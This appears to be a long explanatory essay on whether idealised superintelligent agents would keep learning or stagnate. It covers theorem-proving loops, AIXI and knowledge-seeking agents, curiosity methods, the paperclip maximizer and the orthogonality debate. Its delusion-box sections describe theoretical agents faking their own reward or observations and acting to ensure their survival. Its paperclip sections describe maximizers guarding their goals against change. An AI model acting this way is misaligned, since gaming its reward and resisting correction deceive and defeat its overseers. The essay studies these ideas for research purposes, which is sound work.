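Some researchers hope that formal mathematics can keep such a loop going. Computer scientist Christian Szegedy wants AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a form that machines can check. According to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he expects this to provide data for training models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields. Princeton University's talk abstract *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* describes a related hope that checked proofs will help AI systems surpass the experts they learned from. It cites evidence that a model can sometimes escape a "cognitive well", a way of reasoning that it can't improve by small changes, but acknowledges important hurdles.

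Chen and Li (2026) give the idea some mathematical support in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They model theorems as points in a network, each linked to its neighbours. The conjecturer moves at random from one theorem to a neighbour, which the prover then tries to prove. If the network is well connected and training improves the prover as they assume, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially.

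A machine can keep producing new theorems for ever without learning anything, though, just by joining true statements together. Chen and Li recognise that real conjecturers drift towards artificial complexity, so they propose a measure of how varied a set of theorems is, and a conjecturer that tries to increase it. But theorems can be very different from each other and still all be pointless.

Translation adds another difficulty, because Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement matches what its human author meant. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 machine-translated problems and used a language model to remove those that translation errors had made impossible to prove, which left 3,323.

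Even a perfect translation of all existing mathematics would be finite, and after that the loop would have to choose its own goals. In Bailey and colleagues' system, a component called the Guide kept the invented problems useful by judging their relevance to a human list of unsolved problems. The Guide did not learn. They expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone changes as the solver improves. There is an endless supply of problems whose solutions a machine can check, but nobody has shown that a machine can keep finding ones worth solving.

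In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang calls verification "the real gap" in self-improving AI, because a system that can't tell good results from bad may halt after one loop. He adds that people still decide which part of its code an AI should improve. The Lean experiments suggest that choosing goals would remain a problem even if verification were solved. Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, is more optimistic. He thinks solutions already exist for every obstacle and only need refining, and he puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five.

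### Whether more compute removes the plateaus

More compute alone did not remove a plateau in any of these experiments. Running the six self-training methods for longer made the models worse, and extra attempts without invented problems did not prove the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training had left unproved. Progress resumed or lasted longer when researchers changed something else, such as the filter, the reward or the source of problems. Progress also lasted longer in larger models, but they have more knowledge from pretraining as well as more capacity. The self-trained models all had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about when a leading system of 2026 would stall.

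A mind with unlimited compute would not need most of this machinery. It could solve every problem on Bailey and colleagues' list that has a proof by checking every possible proof in turn, without stepping stones. The estimated ceiling of 67.1 per cent applies to training a neural network, not to this kind of search. R-Zero's difficulty would remain wherever there is no checker, because a mind that relies only on votes among its own answers gets no closer to the truth by counting more of them. Once the mind had finished the list, it would have to decide what to prove next, which depends on what it wants.

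## AIXI and its variants: the same unlimited compute with different goals

Self-training systems stall for several reasons, which are hard to separate in a real system. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has no limit on compute, and researchers can change its goal without changing anything else. The web demonstration AIXIjs describes AIXI and its variants as attempts to define "what would constitute rational behavior if computation weren't an issue".

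### AIXI's formula

AIXI lives in steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Its task, as Hutter describes it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is to maximise the sum of its future rewards. If its life ends at step m, it chooses its next action by this rule:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ(p) 2^(−|p|),

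where the last sum includes every program p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each p is a program that might be running the world. U is a universal machine, which runs p with the agent's actions as input. A program counts only if it outputs everything the agent has perceived so far and the future percepts under consideration. |p| is the program's length in bits, and a matching program gets a weight of 2^−|p|, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20. AIXI therefore considers every computable world that fits its experience and gives simpler ones more weight.

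The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The rest of the formula describes how AIXI plans. It sums (Σ) over all possible percepts, using the weights, because it can't choose which one it gets. At each step it takes the best action (max), given what it will have seen by then. The "arg max" at the front picks out the first action of the best plan.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average: across all computable worlds, using AIXI's own weights, no other agent can expect more reward. AIXI may still do badly in a particular world. It is also uncomputable, partly because some of the programs it would have to check never finish. It can therefore do more than any finite number of computing steps would allow, including answering questions that no program can settle.

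### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI explores when it expects the results to increase its later reward, not for the sake of exploring. Genewein and colleagues note that it "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment.

Suppose an agent with 99 rounds left can pull one of two levers. Lever A always gives 0.5 points. Lever B gives either 1 point every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks the chance that it gives points is p. If the agent tries B, it loses half a point if B gives nothing and gains half a point in each of the 99 rounds if B gives 1. The trial is worthwhile only if p is more than 1 in 100. If the agent puts the chance at 1 in 200, it will pull lever A in every remaining round. It learns nothing about lever B by pulling A, so it will never find out if it was wrong. With 999 rounds left, it would have tried lever B at once.

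More compute would not help, because the agent has already made the best decision given its beliefs and its goal. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that the resulting loss can be permanent. Aslanides explains in *AIXIJS* (2016) that in some computable worlds, from some point on, AIXI always does worse than the best policy by half the full range of possible values.

AIXI's starting beliefs can stop it even earlier. The weights depend on the choice of universal machine U, and a perverse choice can make almost any danger seem likely. In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, a simplified AIXI starts in the corner of a maze, believing that the neighbouring squares are probably traps where it would lose 5 points per step for ever. It loses only 1 point per step by waiting, so it stays in the corner and never learns that the maze has no traps.

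One remedy is to add curiosity. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp normally behaves like AIXI, but whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, it explores for a while. This threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent keeps returning to exploration, though exploring takes up a shrinking share of its life. If it discounts the future in a suitable way, its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable world. BayesExp has no more compute than AIXI, but it does better in the long run because it also values information.

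### Agents that want to know

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau removed AIXI's reward, so the agent no longer needs a "teacher" to decide what to reward. Its utility depends instead on what it finds out. Two versions of this agent share AIXI's beliefs and way of planning, but each maximises a different quantity.

The entropy-seeking agent wants percepts that it can't predict. If ξ is the probability it gives to a series of future percepts, after averaging over all the worlds it considers possible, the value of a plan is

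V_entropy = the expected value of log₂(1/ξ(future percepts)).

The less likely a percept is, the more it is worth, and a certain one is worth nothing.

The information-seeking agent wants to find out which world it is in. Let w(ν) be its current belief in a possible world ν. The value of a plan is then

V_information = Σ w(ν) × KL(ν, ξ), summed over all possible worlds ν.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how much better someone who knew ν was the true world could predict the percepts than the agent can. The sum equals how much the agent expects its uncertainty about the world to fall.

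The two values differ by the noise the agent expects:

V_entropy = V_information + expected noise.

The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms that the two agents have the same goal in a world without chance, where the noise is zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that in any deterministic computable world, each agent eventually does as well by its own standard as the best policy would.

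The entropy-seeker loses this guarantee when the world contains chance, because noise can distract it from learning anything else. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, prove that the information-seeker doesn't treat noise as information. It also avoids traps it could never leave, and it learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. AIXI learns the value of its own way of acting but may stay wrong about the alternatives. In the lever example, the information-seeker would try lever B immediately because, even at odds of 1 in 200, it expects to learn about 0.045 bits from B and nothing from A.

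### A coin-flipping machine and a locked box

Suppose that every round, each agent can either watch a machine toss fair coins or unlock a box and read the number inside. The number is from 1 to 8, all equally likely, and never changes. Watching the machine gives 0.1 points per round, and opening the box gives none. To keep the example small, the agents consider only eight possible worlds, one for each number. Each agent slightly prefers to get what it wants sooner.

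The machine gives one bit of entropy per coin but no information, because the agents already know the coins are fair. The box gives three bits of each, since log₂ 8 = 3, but only the first time.

| Agent | Machine tosses one coin per round | Machine tosses ten coins per round | After learning the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (AIXI) | stays at the machine | stays at the machine | would stay at the machine |
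| Entropy-seeking | opens the box, then watches the coins | never opens the box | watches the coins for ever |
| Information-seeking | opens the box | opens the box | acts at random |

The reward-seeker watches the coins only for the reward. If the number were a code that doubled the machine's reward, the reward-seeker would open the box as long as at least three rounds were left. The entropy-seeker prefers three bits to one but ten bits to three, so with ten coins it watches them for its whole life and never learns a fact it could have learned in one round.

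Once the information-seeker has learned everything there is to learn, it has no reason to prefer one action to another. It isn't bored, even in the sense of receiving a signal to do something else, because no other action is better. It has stagnated because there is nothing new to learn, and it would open a second locked box if someone brought one.

The agent would behave differently if the coins had an unknown bias. If every bias were equally likely at the start, the tosses would keep providing information about the bias, but in the long run each additional bit would take four times as many tosses as the one before.

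### The agents in a maze

Aslanides built working approximations of these agents, and the code for the reward-seekers and the knowledge-seekers differs only in the one line that defines the agent's goal. Their compute was far from unlimited. In a typical run, an agent simulated 600 possible futures, each six steps long, before each move. The maze was a 10-by-10 grid with a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four when the agent stood on it.

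In one test, the agents started next to a source of random percepts. The entropy-seekers stayed and watched it, while the information-seeker left to explore.

In another test, without the extra noise, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. The information-seeker visited an average of 77 per cent of the reachable squares in 200 steps, though this varied widely between runs. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random. Two versions of the entropy-seeker visited about 66 per cent. They stopped at the dispenser because its irregular payouts were the only thing in the maze they could not predict.

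When Aslanides gave the information-seeker a different set of hypotheses, in which each square might contain a dispenser regardless of the others, it explored 99 per cent of the same maze. After finding one dispenser, the agent was still uncertain about the rest of the maze. How much an agent can learn from its surroundings therefore depends partly on what it initially thinks possible.

The entropy-seekers also collected more reward than the reward-seeker in the test with the known maze. They were good at finding noise, and in this maze the noise came from the same place as the reward. Aslanides had expected the reward-seeker to do at least as well and could not explain the result, so it is weak evidence that curiosity helps an agent collect reward.

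### The delusion box

An agent that cares about its percepts may find it easier to change them than to change the world. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its surroundings. The agent can program the box to replace its percepts with anything it likes. They considered four agents as powerful as AIXI but with different goals, and concluded that three would use the box.

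The reward-seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step, but only once it is fairly sure that the box works. If r is the average reward it can get without the box, the probability it assigns to the box working must be above 1/(2 − r), which is about 67 per cent when r is 0.5 and about 91 per cent when r is 0.9. Aslanides' maze has a similar square, which sets all future rewards to the maximum. When the reward-seeker notices the square, it stops looking for the dispenser and goes straight there. After that, every action earns the same reward.

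An agent whose goal is defined by what it would observe on achieving it fakes those observations if that is quicker than doing the work. An agent whose goal is to predict its percepts correctly programs the box to show something predictable, since its predictions about the real world might be wrong.

The knowledge-seeker has no reason to keep using the box. It wrote the program that runs in the box, so it can't learn anything about the outside world from the output, and it learns nothing else while the box is on. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but don't fully prove them. Their knowledge-seeker is also the entropy-seeking kind, so it is immune to false percepts it can predict but could still get stuck watching real noise, such as the output of a coin-flipping machine.

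Ring and Orseau then let the surroundings rewrite the agent's program, so that the agent can in effect die. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it exists and so only needs to keep existing. An agent that wants only to survive may stop exploring. If it has learned that an action would delete it for a moment, it will never try that action again, so it will never discover whether the action has since become harmless. The knowledge-seeker still seeks knowledge, but more cautiously.

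*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends another solution, defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its percepts. Such an agent gains nothing by deceiving itself, just as a person who wants to be healthy gains nothing by forging a blood test. But the model has to be accurate. In the article's example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

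The agent that wants to predict its percepts resembles the creature in a well-known objection to theories that the brain works to minimise surprise, such as Karl Friston's free-energy principle. Nothing surprising happens in an empty dark room, so a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise should find one and stay there. Defenders reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. People expect to eat, move around and meet others, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise them more than an ordinary day. This explains why people leave, but only by counting their needs among their expectations, and a creature that expected darkness and silence would still have no reason to leave.

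### Curiosity in machines that exist

Researchers who build curious machines have had to decide between the same goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, had proposed by the early 1990s that a machine should earn reward for learning instead of for being surprised. In one form of the idea, it stores everything it has perceived and looks for ways to compress the record, which means describing it in fewer bits without losing anything. Its reward is the compression progress:

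reward = length of the description before learning − length after learning.

Suppose the machine records 1,000 binary digits that repeat every ten digits. Before it finds the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. Afterwards it needs only the ten digits and an instruction to repeat them, perhaps 60 bits in all, so it earns a reward of about 940. Another 1,000 digits of the same pattern earn it almost nothing, because it can already compress them. A thousand digits of random static earn it nothing either, because they have no pattern it can use to shorten them. Both are boring to such a machine, in the sense that they give it no reason to keep observing.

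Aslanides describes the entropy-seeking agent as closely related to Schmidhuber's curious learner, since both measure their success in bits. But the entropy-seeker would stay at the coin-flipping machine, while Schmidhuber's learner would leave.

Unlimited compute would make compression progress harder. A limited machine can return to an old record years later and notice a pattern it had missed. A mind with AIXI's powers would find every pattern in its record immediately, so any further progress would have to come from new percepts. A mind that could carry out any finite number of steps, but not infinitely many, would be in between, because it might keep finding shorter descriptions of its old percepts.

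Many later systems nevertheless earned reward for prediction error, which left them open to the noisy TV problem. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving curious agents an action that switched it to a random picture. The television greatly slowed their progress through the maze. Hou, An and Du (2025) explain in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that such agents confuse uncertainty that more data can reduce, such as how a corridor continues, with uncertainty that it can't, such as what the next frame of static will be.

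Researchers have tried to estimate the two separately and give reward only for the first. According to Hou and colleagues, this usually requires either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data, and until the agent has enough data, noise dominates its exploration. They use a reward closer to Schmidhuber's:

reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

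One neural network predicts what the agent will see next. A second estimates what the first network's error would have been before its latest update. If the error for a stretch of corridor falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent receives a reward of ln(0.8/0.5), about 0.47, but it receives nothing if the error for the television stays at 0.9. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In their tests, the agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze than agents using earlier methods, and scored higher in Atari video games.

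Other methods also cope with noise in simple settings. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that visited an entire 256-by-256 grid world even though part of it showed random colours. But Hou and colleagues still call reliable exploration around such noise an open problem. An ideal information-seeker solves it by definition, but real agents find it difficult because they can't tell in advance whether something that looks random has a pattern they haven't found yet.

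### How long an information-seeker can keep learning

The information-seeker always wants to learn more, so how long it continues depends on its world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, it can expect to gain only a finite amount of information, even over an endless life. With the locked box, the total is three bits. AIXI's weights cover infinitely many worlds and have infinite total uncertainty, so they set no such limit in advance.

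Any particular computable world does set a limit. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's world is 1,000 bits long. The agent initially gives that program a weight of 2^−1000. Each bit of evidence for it doubles the weight, which can never exceed 1. The agent's percepts can therefore provide at most 1,000 bits of evidence for the true program over the agent's own overall prediction, however long the agent lives. That evidence may arrive within seconds or be spread over billions of years. A world with a longer program can provide more, but a world with simple laws and a simple beginning, such as a Game of Life board that starts from a simple pattern, provides little, however complicated it looks.

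The agent never becomes completely certain, though. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. The agent can rule this out by waiting until Wednesday, but the same hypothesis about the following Tuesday remains. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, so these doubts matter less and less.

This limit leaves out mathematics. If an information-seeker with AIXI's powers knew that the box contained the correct product of two enormous numbers, it would learn nothing by opening the box, because it would already know the product. Such an agent is defined to know everything that can be calculated from a hypothesis as soon as it has the hypothesis. The limit therefore does not apply to a mind that has to work out the consequences of what it knows, and such a mind might still find endless novelty in mathematics.

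Nobody can build AIXI or the ideal knowledge-seekers. Leike and Hutter prove that an ordinary program can approximate a knowledge-seeker in a weak sense. In any situation, the program can keep revising its choice until it settles on a nearly optimal one, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Genewein and colleagues add that simple approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute to improve steadily. AIXI also considers only computable worlds. Because it is not computable itself, it can't think of itself as part of such a world, unlike an agent made of cells on a Game of Life board.

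The theory strongly supports the motivation claim for agents of this kind. With the same beliefs and the same unlimited compute, one agent gives up exploring, another watches coins forever, and a third learns everything it can. But this result is partly built into the formula, which specifies the goal separately, so no amount of compute can change it. A trained neural network has no separately specified goal, so we can't infer from the theory whether its goals would stay the same as it became more capable.

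Researchers can design a variant of AIXI to maximize almost any quantity, including the number of paperclips it sees. As the delusion box suggests, such an agent might prefer to fake the sight of paperclips. To get real ones, researchers would have to define the goal in terms of the world itself.

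## The paperclip maximizer: a mind that never gets bored

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary machine whose only goal is for the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible. It may be far more intelligent than any person, but it uses its intelligence only to make paperclips or prepare to make them. It cares about real paperclips, so seeing fake ones in a delusion box would not satisfy it. Philosophers and AI researchers use the example to ask whether a very intelligent mind would tire of such a goal and replace it with a better one.

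### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a mind of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis* because intelligence and goals can be pictured as perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a possible mind. Besides the paperclip maximizer, his examples include a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever.

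Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve a given end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way but is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning and might, for example, book all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine might fail to see that paperclips are pointless and still be better than people at engineering.

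The thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online encyclopaedia about AI alignment, distinguishes two forms of the claim. The weak form is that at least one possible design pursues paperclips intelligently. The strong form adds that such a machine needn't be any more complicated or defective than its goal requires. To support this, the article imagines aliens who pay people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, and they would still remember to eat. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason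 the same way. The strong form would be false if the machine could keep its goal only through a blind spot that hid how pointless paperclips are. The paid workers wouldn't need that blind spot, so they could be more intelligent than the machine.

Arbital also cites formulas for agents with enormous compute, such as the variants of AIXI, that can pursue any goal they are given. These formulas support the thesis most strongly for minds with unlimited compute. But the simplest ones describe agents that can't modify themselves, so they don't show what a mind would do if it could rewrite its own goals.

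Bostrom thinks the maximizer would usually leave its goals alone. If it started to care about something else, it would make fewer paperclips, which is a bad result by its present standard. He allows that a mind might change its goals to win the trust of others, or delete part of a goal that took up too much storage for the difference it made. A mind with unlimited memory would have only the first reason.

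### Boredom as a human value

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities he would most want the future to keep. He thinks some repetition shouldn't be boring. Nobody would be better off tired of breathing, or of changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. Between these extremes, he thinks people should look for novelty in activities that can still teach them something. Playing one level of a video game for ever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time.

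Boredom probably evolved because it made people try new things as well as repeat what already worked. But people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use contraception. Yudkowsky concludes that a steady supply of moderate novelty is a terminal goal for humans, and that other minds need not share it. He imagines aliens who play the best level of the best video game ever made, over and over, while unconscious machines search for a better one. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* adds that an AI that did get bored would probably find different things boring than people do.

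Several readers doubted that Yudkowsky had described human boredom correctly. The first to reply knew of many people who were happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and wanted a new car for its status rather than for anything they might learn from it. Another pointed out that some people play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with great pleasure. Yudkowsky had said he was describing how boredom should work in the long run, and that the actual emotion probably works differently. Still, if some people can do largely without novelty, a machine presumably could too.

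### When the maximizer stops exploring

A paperclip maximizer would still explore, because better methods make more paperclips. Yudkowsky expects it to do a lot of research at first and less as the improvements get smaller, until it spends nearly all its time using the best method it has found.

For example, suppose a maximizer can give up one period's output to carry out a research project. The first project raises its output by 10 per cent, and each later one raises it by half as much as the one before. If n periods are left, a project that raises output by a fraction g costs one period's output and adds g in each of the other n − 1 periods. It is worth doing only if

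g × (n − 1) > 1.

With 100 periods left, the first project scores 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, so the maximizer does it. The fourth scores 0.0125 × 96 = 1.2, which is still enough, but the fifth scores 0.00625 × 95, or about 0.6, so the maximizer stops after four projects and makes paperclips the same way for the remaining 96 periods. With 1,000 periods left, it stops after seven projects, and with a million, after 17.

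The result changes if the gains shrink more slowly or don't shrink at all:

| Gain from each project | Projects with 100 periods left | Projects with 1,000 periods left |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 4 | 7 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the project's number) | 9 | 90 |
| 10% every time | 89 | 989 |

In the first row, even an endless series of projects would raise output by about 21 per cent, so the maximizer soon has little left to find. In the last row, it keeps researching until only 11 periods are left, and by then 89 projects have multiplied its output by about 4,800. The goal and the intelligence are the same in every row, so the richness of the environment determines how long the maximizer keeps learning. In Zhu and Van Roy's shop with the endless catalogue, a profit maximizer would keep trying new products until shortly before the shop closed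 for good.

However, the maximizer benefits only from knowledge that helps it make paperclips, so it would ignore a deep theorem that had no use in a factory.

Unlimited compute would make the maximizer think more, because calculation would no longer use up resources that could go into paperclips. It would carry out any calculation that might help even slightly, and only experiments would still take resources away from paperclips. Nobody knows whether this thinking would ever end, because that depends on whether there are always better ways to make paperclips left to discover through mathematics.

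In another example, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake but can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When it no longer expects to find a noticeably better one, it turns the other galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time.

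If boredom is only a signal and not a feeling, this superintelligence has something like it, but the signal discourages it from trying new recipes rather than from eating the same cheesecake again.

### Curiosity without a taste for discovery

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind doesn't need curiosity to make discoveries nobody could foresee, because it can estimate the value of information without enjoying the search for it. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and find treasure. Suppose that digging up such a patch takes the maximizer as much effort as making five paperclips, and one patch in a hundred contains enough metal for 1,000. An average dig then yields metal for ten, so the maximizer will dig. It could also notice that seemingly useless investigations have often turned out to be useful, and set aside some time for them.

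People are often not curious about what is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares note that students tend to find the mathematics of lightning boring, though it has far more practical value than stories about an angry Thor. They compare a maximizer that chose to enjoy discovery to a person who took a drug to enjoy opening car doors. People open car doors to go somewhere, and delighting in the doors might distract them from the journey.

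In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares makes a related distinction between curiosity as a set of useful behaviours, as the drive that evolution used to produce them, and as something people value for its own sake. An AI will probably need the behaviours, but that doesn't mean it will value curiosity. One reader compared a kitten with a robot cat. The kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot. A large group of robots might even explore best if none of them were curious and each stubbornly followed a different theory until it succeeded or failed.

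Another reader expected powerful AI systems to have a curiosity drive anyway. A superintelligence could plan its exploration without one, but rewarding curiosity is an effective way to train a system to become intelligent in the first place. The supplement's answer is that such an AI might later replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. By Bostrom's reasoning about goals, though, it would do this only if it valued discovery as a means to something else. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake, like the knowledge-seeking variants of AIXI, would have the same reason to protect its curiosity as the maximizer has to protect its interest in paperclips.

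### Whether a superintelligence would keep a trivial goal

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) records a disagreement between Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, about whether Bostrom's orthogonality thesis matters in practice. Goertzel accepted that it might be true in principle but doubted that real minds would combine great intelligence with a foolish goal. He proposed an *interdependency thesis* instead, which says that minds at different levels of intelligence will tend to have different goals. Calculating pi takes little intelligence, so he thought that if somebody gave a superintelligence this goal and connected it to the real world, a less idiotic goal would probably replace calculating pi. He accused Bostrom of treating intelligence as if it existed in a mathematical vacuum. He also doubted that "optimizing" would usefully describe what a superintelligence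 did. A dog might similarly see people as creatures that eat and mate, which is true but leaves out most of their lives.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), didn't see why a machine would decide that its goal was stupid. It would need some other standard to judge the goal by, and a machine that cares only about digits of pi has none. This is a good answer if the machine's goal is already fixed, but it doesn't address Goertzel's further claim about which minds people are likely to produce. Goertzel still disagrees with Yudkowsky, and published *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* in reply to the 2025 book.

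One reader thought pi was a poor example of a boring goal, because people happily spend their lives proving theorems about it, inventing faster ways to calculate it and building computers to do so. Pi is therefore a richer subject than Goertzel suggested, although few of these people want only the next digit. A machine that wanted only the next digit would study algorithms and computer engineering for as long as they sped up its calculations.

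Muehlhauser's own example was a machine whose final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so such a machine might now have nothing left to do except check the proof. Computing the digits of pi never ends, but some goals can be completed, and a mind with no other goal would then stop growing even in a very rich environment.

### Nick Land and the will to think

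The philosopher Nick Land rejects any separation between intelligence and goals. Some things are useful for almost any goal, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and becoming more efficient or inventive. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro called these basic drives, and Bostrom calls the general idea *instrumental convergence*. Land claims that such drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", as quoted by the blogger Malcolm Pollack in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He argues that every terminal value in nature began as something useful that grew out of proportion. Since intelligence is useful for everything, he expects intelligent minds to pursue more of it above all else, so a superintelligence would outgrow the goal of making paperclips.

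Yudkowsky's account of boredom agrees with much of this history, since he thinks evolution's methods became people's values. But a value can keep guiding behaviour after it stops serving its original purpose, as his example of contraception shows. Many people can also share a means without any of them making it a purpose. Bostrom remarks that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Pollack adds that if nature contains no higher purposes, people are free to choose any goal, and he chooses human goals over the growth of intelligence.

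Another of Land's arguments starts from a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want anyone to die. Land changes the pill so that it would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might alter his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill the *will-to-think*, and asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to what is right. He thinks anyone who answers yes contradicts themselves, because they would have to rely on their intelligence to defend the answer. Readers discuss the passage under *book review xenosystems*, a review of Land's blog posts.

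One reader objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values. The reviewer replied that thinking hard about such questions would itself change his values. The reader answered that some people think about them at length and decide to keep the values they have.

A paperclip maximizer might take Land's pill because it expected to make more paperclips, not because it trusted intelligence. If the pill would triple its output as long as its goal survived, and it would make no paperclips if its goal changed, it should take the pill when the chance of keeping its goal is above one in three. A mind that already had unlimited compute would have less to gain, unless the pill gave it new concepts.

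Another participant said that curiosity and the desire for complexity seem to rise with intelligence, from thermostats through mosquitoes, rats and chimpanzees to people. This is some evidence for Land's view. But all the animals here evolved, and evolution favours curiosity where exploring helps an animal survive or reproduce. So we can't tell from this sequence whether intelligence produces curiosity by itself or only where curiosity has those benefits.

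Land's view is most plausible where minds compete. As the reviewer observes, a mind that refuses to keep thinking will eventually be at a disadvantage. A maximizer with dangerous rivals could therefore never safely stop its research, and would behave like the maximizer in the last row of the table. It might seem to value intelligence for its own sake, but it would go back to making paperclips if its rivals disappeared.

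### Minds that form their own goals

Goertzel and Land both question whether an intelligent mind would keep its goal, and Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, question whether it should start with one. They criticise Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which measures how well an agent achieves goals in many environments, because it takes the goals for granted. Setting a goal already defines a problem, and they argue that general intelligence begins earlier, with finding or forming the problem. Giving the agent every goal at once would not help, because pursuing some would hinder others. The agent needs a point of view from which some things matter more than others, and Weinbaum and Veitas think it may acquire this gradually, by interacting with other agents whose goals are also still forming.

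If they are right, a paperclip maximizer is very good at only part of what intelligence involves. Its goals and abilities would also be hard to compare separately, because both would develop through the same process.

Arbital replies that broader definitions of intelligence don't change what a machine can do. If a machine can surround a star with collectors to capture its energy, people will have to deal with it whether or not they call it intelligent. A maximizer also has to set itself many problems that nobody gave it. It might take up geology to get more metal, and it would need rocketry to reach other planets. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change such subgoals regularly while its final goal stays the same.

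These replies work for a mind that already has a final goal, but they don't explain how a mind comes to have one. Weinbaum and Veitas may be right that goals and abilities develop together at first. They would need another argument to show that goals must keep changing after that, since a mind might form its goals gradually and then protect them.

### Whether efficient search already amounts to boredom

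Another objection is that the maximizer would keep its goal but still get bored. If boredom is a good way to decide when to explore, a more intelligent mind should have a better version of it rather than none. *Against Against Boredom* describes a simple agent that tries to keep as many future possibilities open as it can. It feels pleasure when their number rises and pain when it falls. When the number stays the same, the agent could in principle feel anything, but people in that position usually suffer. The post suggests that this suffering helps them get out of a rut, and compares it to *simulated annealing*, a search method that sometimes deliberately accepts a worse solution.

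The method is like looking for the highest mountain in fog. A climber who only ever walks uphill will stop at the top of the first hill, so it helps to walk downhill now and then. In the usual version, the search accepts a step that makes things worse by an amount d with probability

e^(−d/T),

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. If d is 5, the search accepts the step 61 per cent of the time when T is 10, 0.7 per cent of the time when T is 1, and practically never when T is 0.1. An efficient search may therefore start out restless, but it settles down, just as the maximizer gives up research when the gains become too small. Yudkowsky wonders whether people also become more tolerant of repetition as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover.

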